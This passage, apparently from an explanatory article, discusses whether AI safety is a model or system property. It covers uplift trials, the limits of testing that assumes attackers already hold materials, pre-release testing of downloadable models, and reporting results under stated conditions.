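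The argument affects uplift trials as well as output filters. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory and all the materials, but a real attacker would have to obtain both. A model that is very helpful in the laboratory may add little to what an attacker can achieve if suppliers check their customers carefully, but it adds more if the checks lapse. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an OpenAI study from early 2024 for measuring only how well people gathered information, when the harder steps are getting materials and doing the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues later tested the laboratory work, but not whether people could get the materials.

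*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts many of its points but argues that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system around it. Before developers know how people will use a model, they also have to decide whether to release it. This decision is especially hard for Reflection AI to correct, because it cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies. Narayanan and Kapoor support some testing before release, in which testers look for early warnings of what attackers could do and measure how much risk the model adds beyond existing models and other technology.

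One compromise is to test the model under stated conditions. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. A developer could likewise report uplift along with the users, tools and outside defences assumed in the trial, and repeat the trial when any of these changes. If the new result is worse, a company that hosts its model can tighten its filters, but copies of a downloadable model stay in use.
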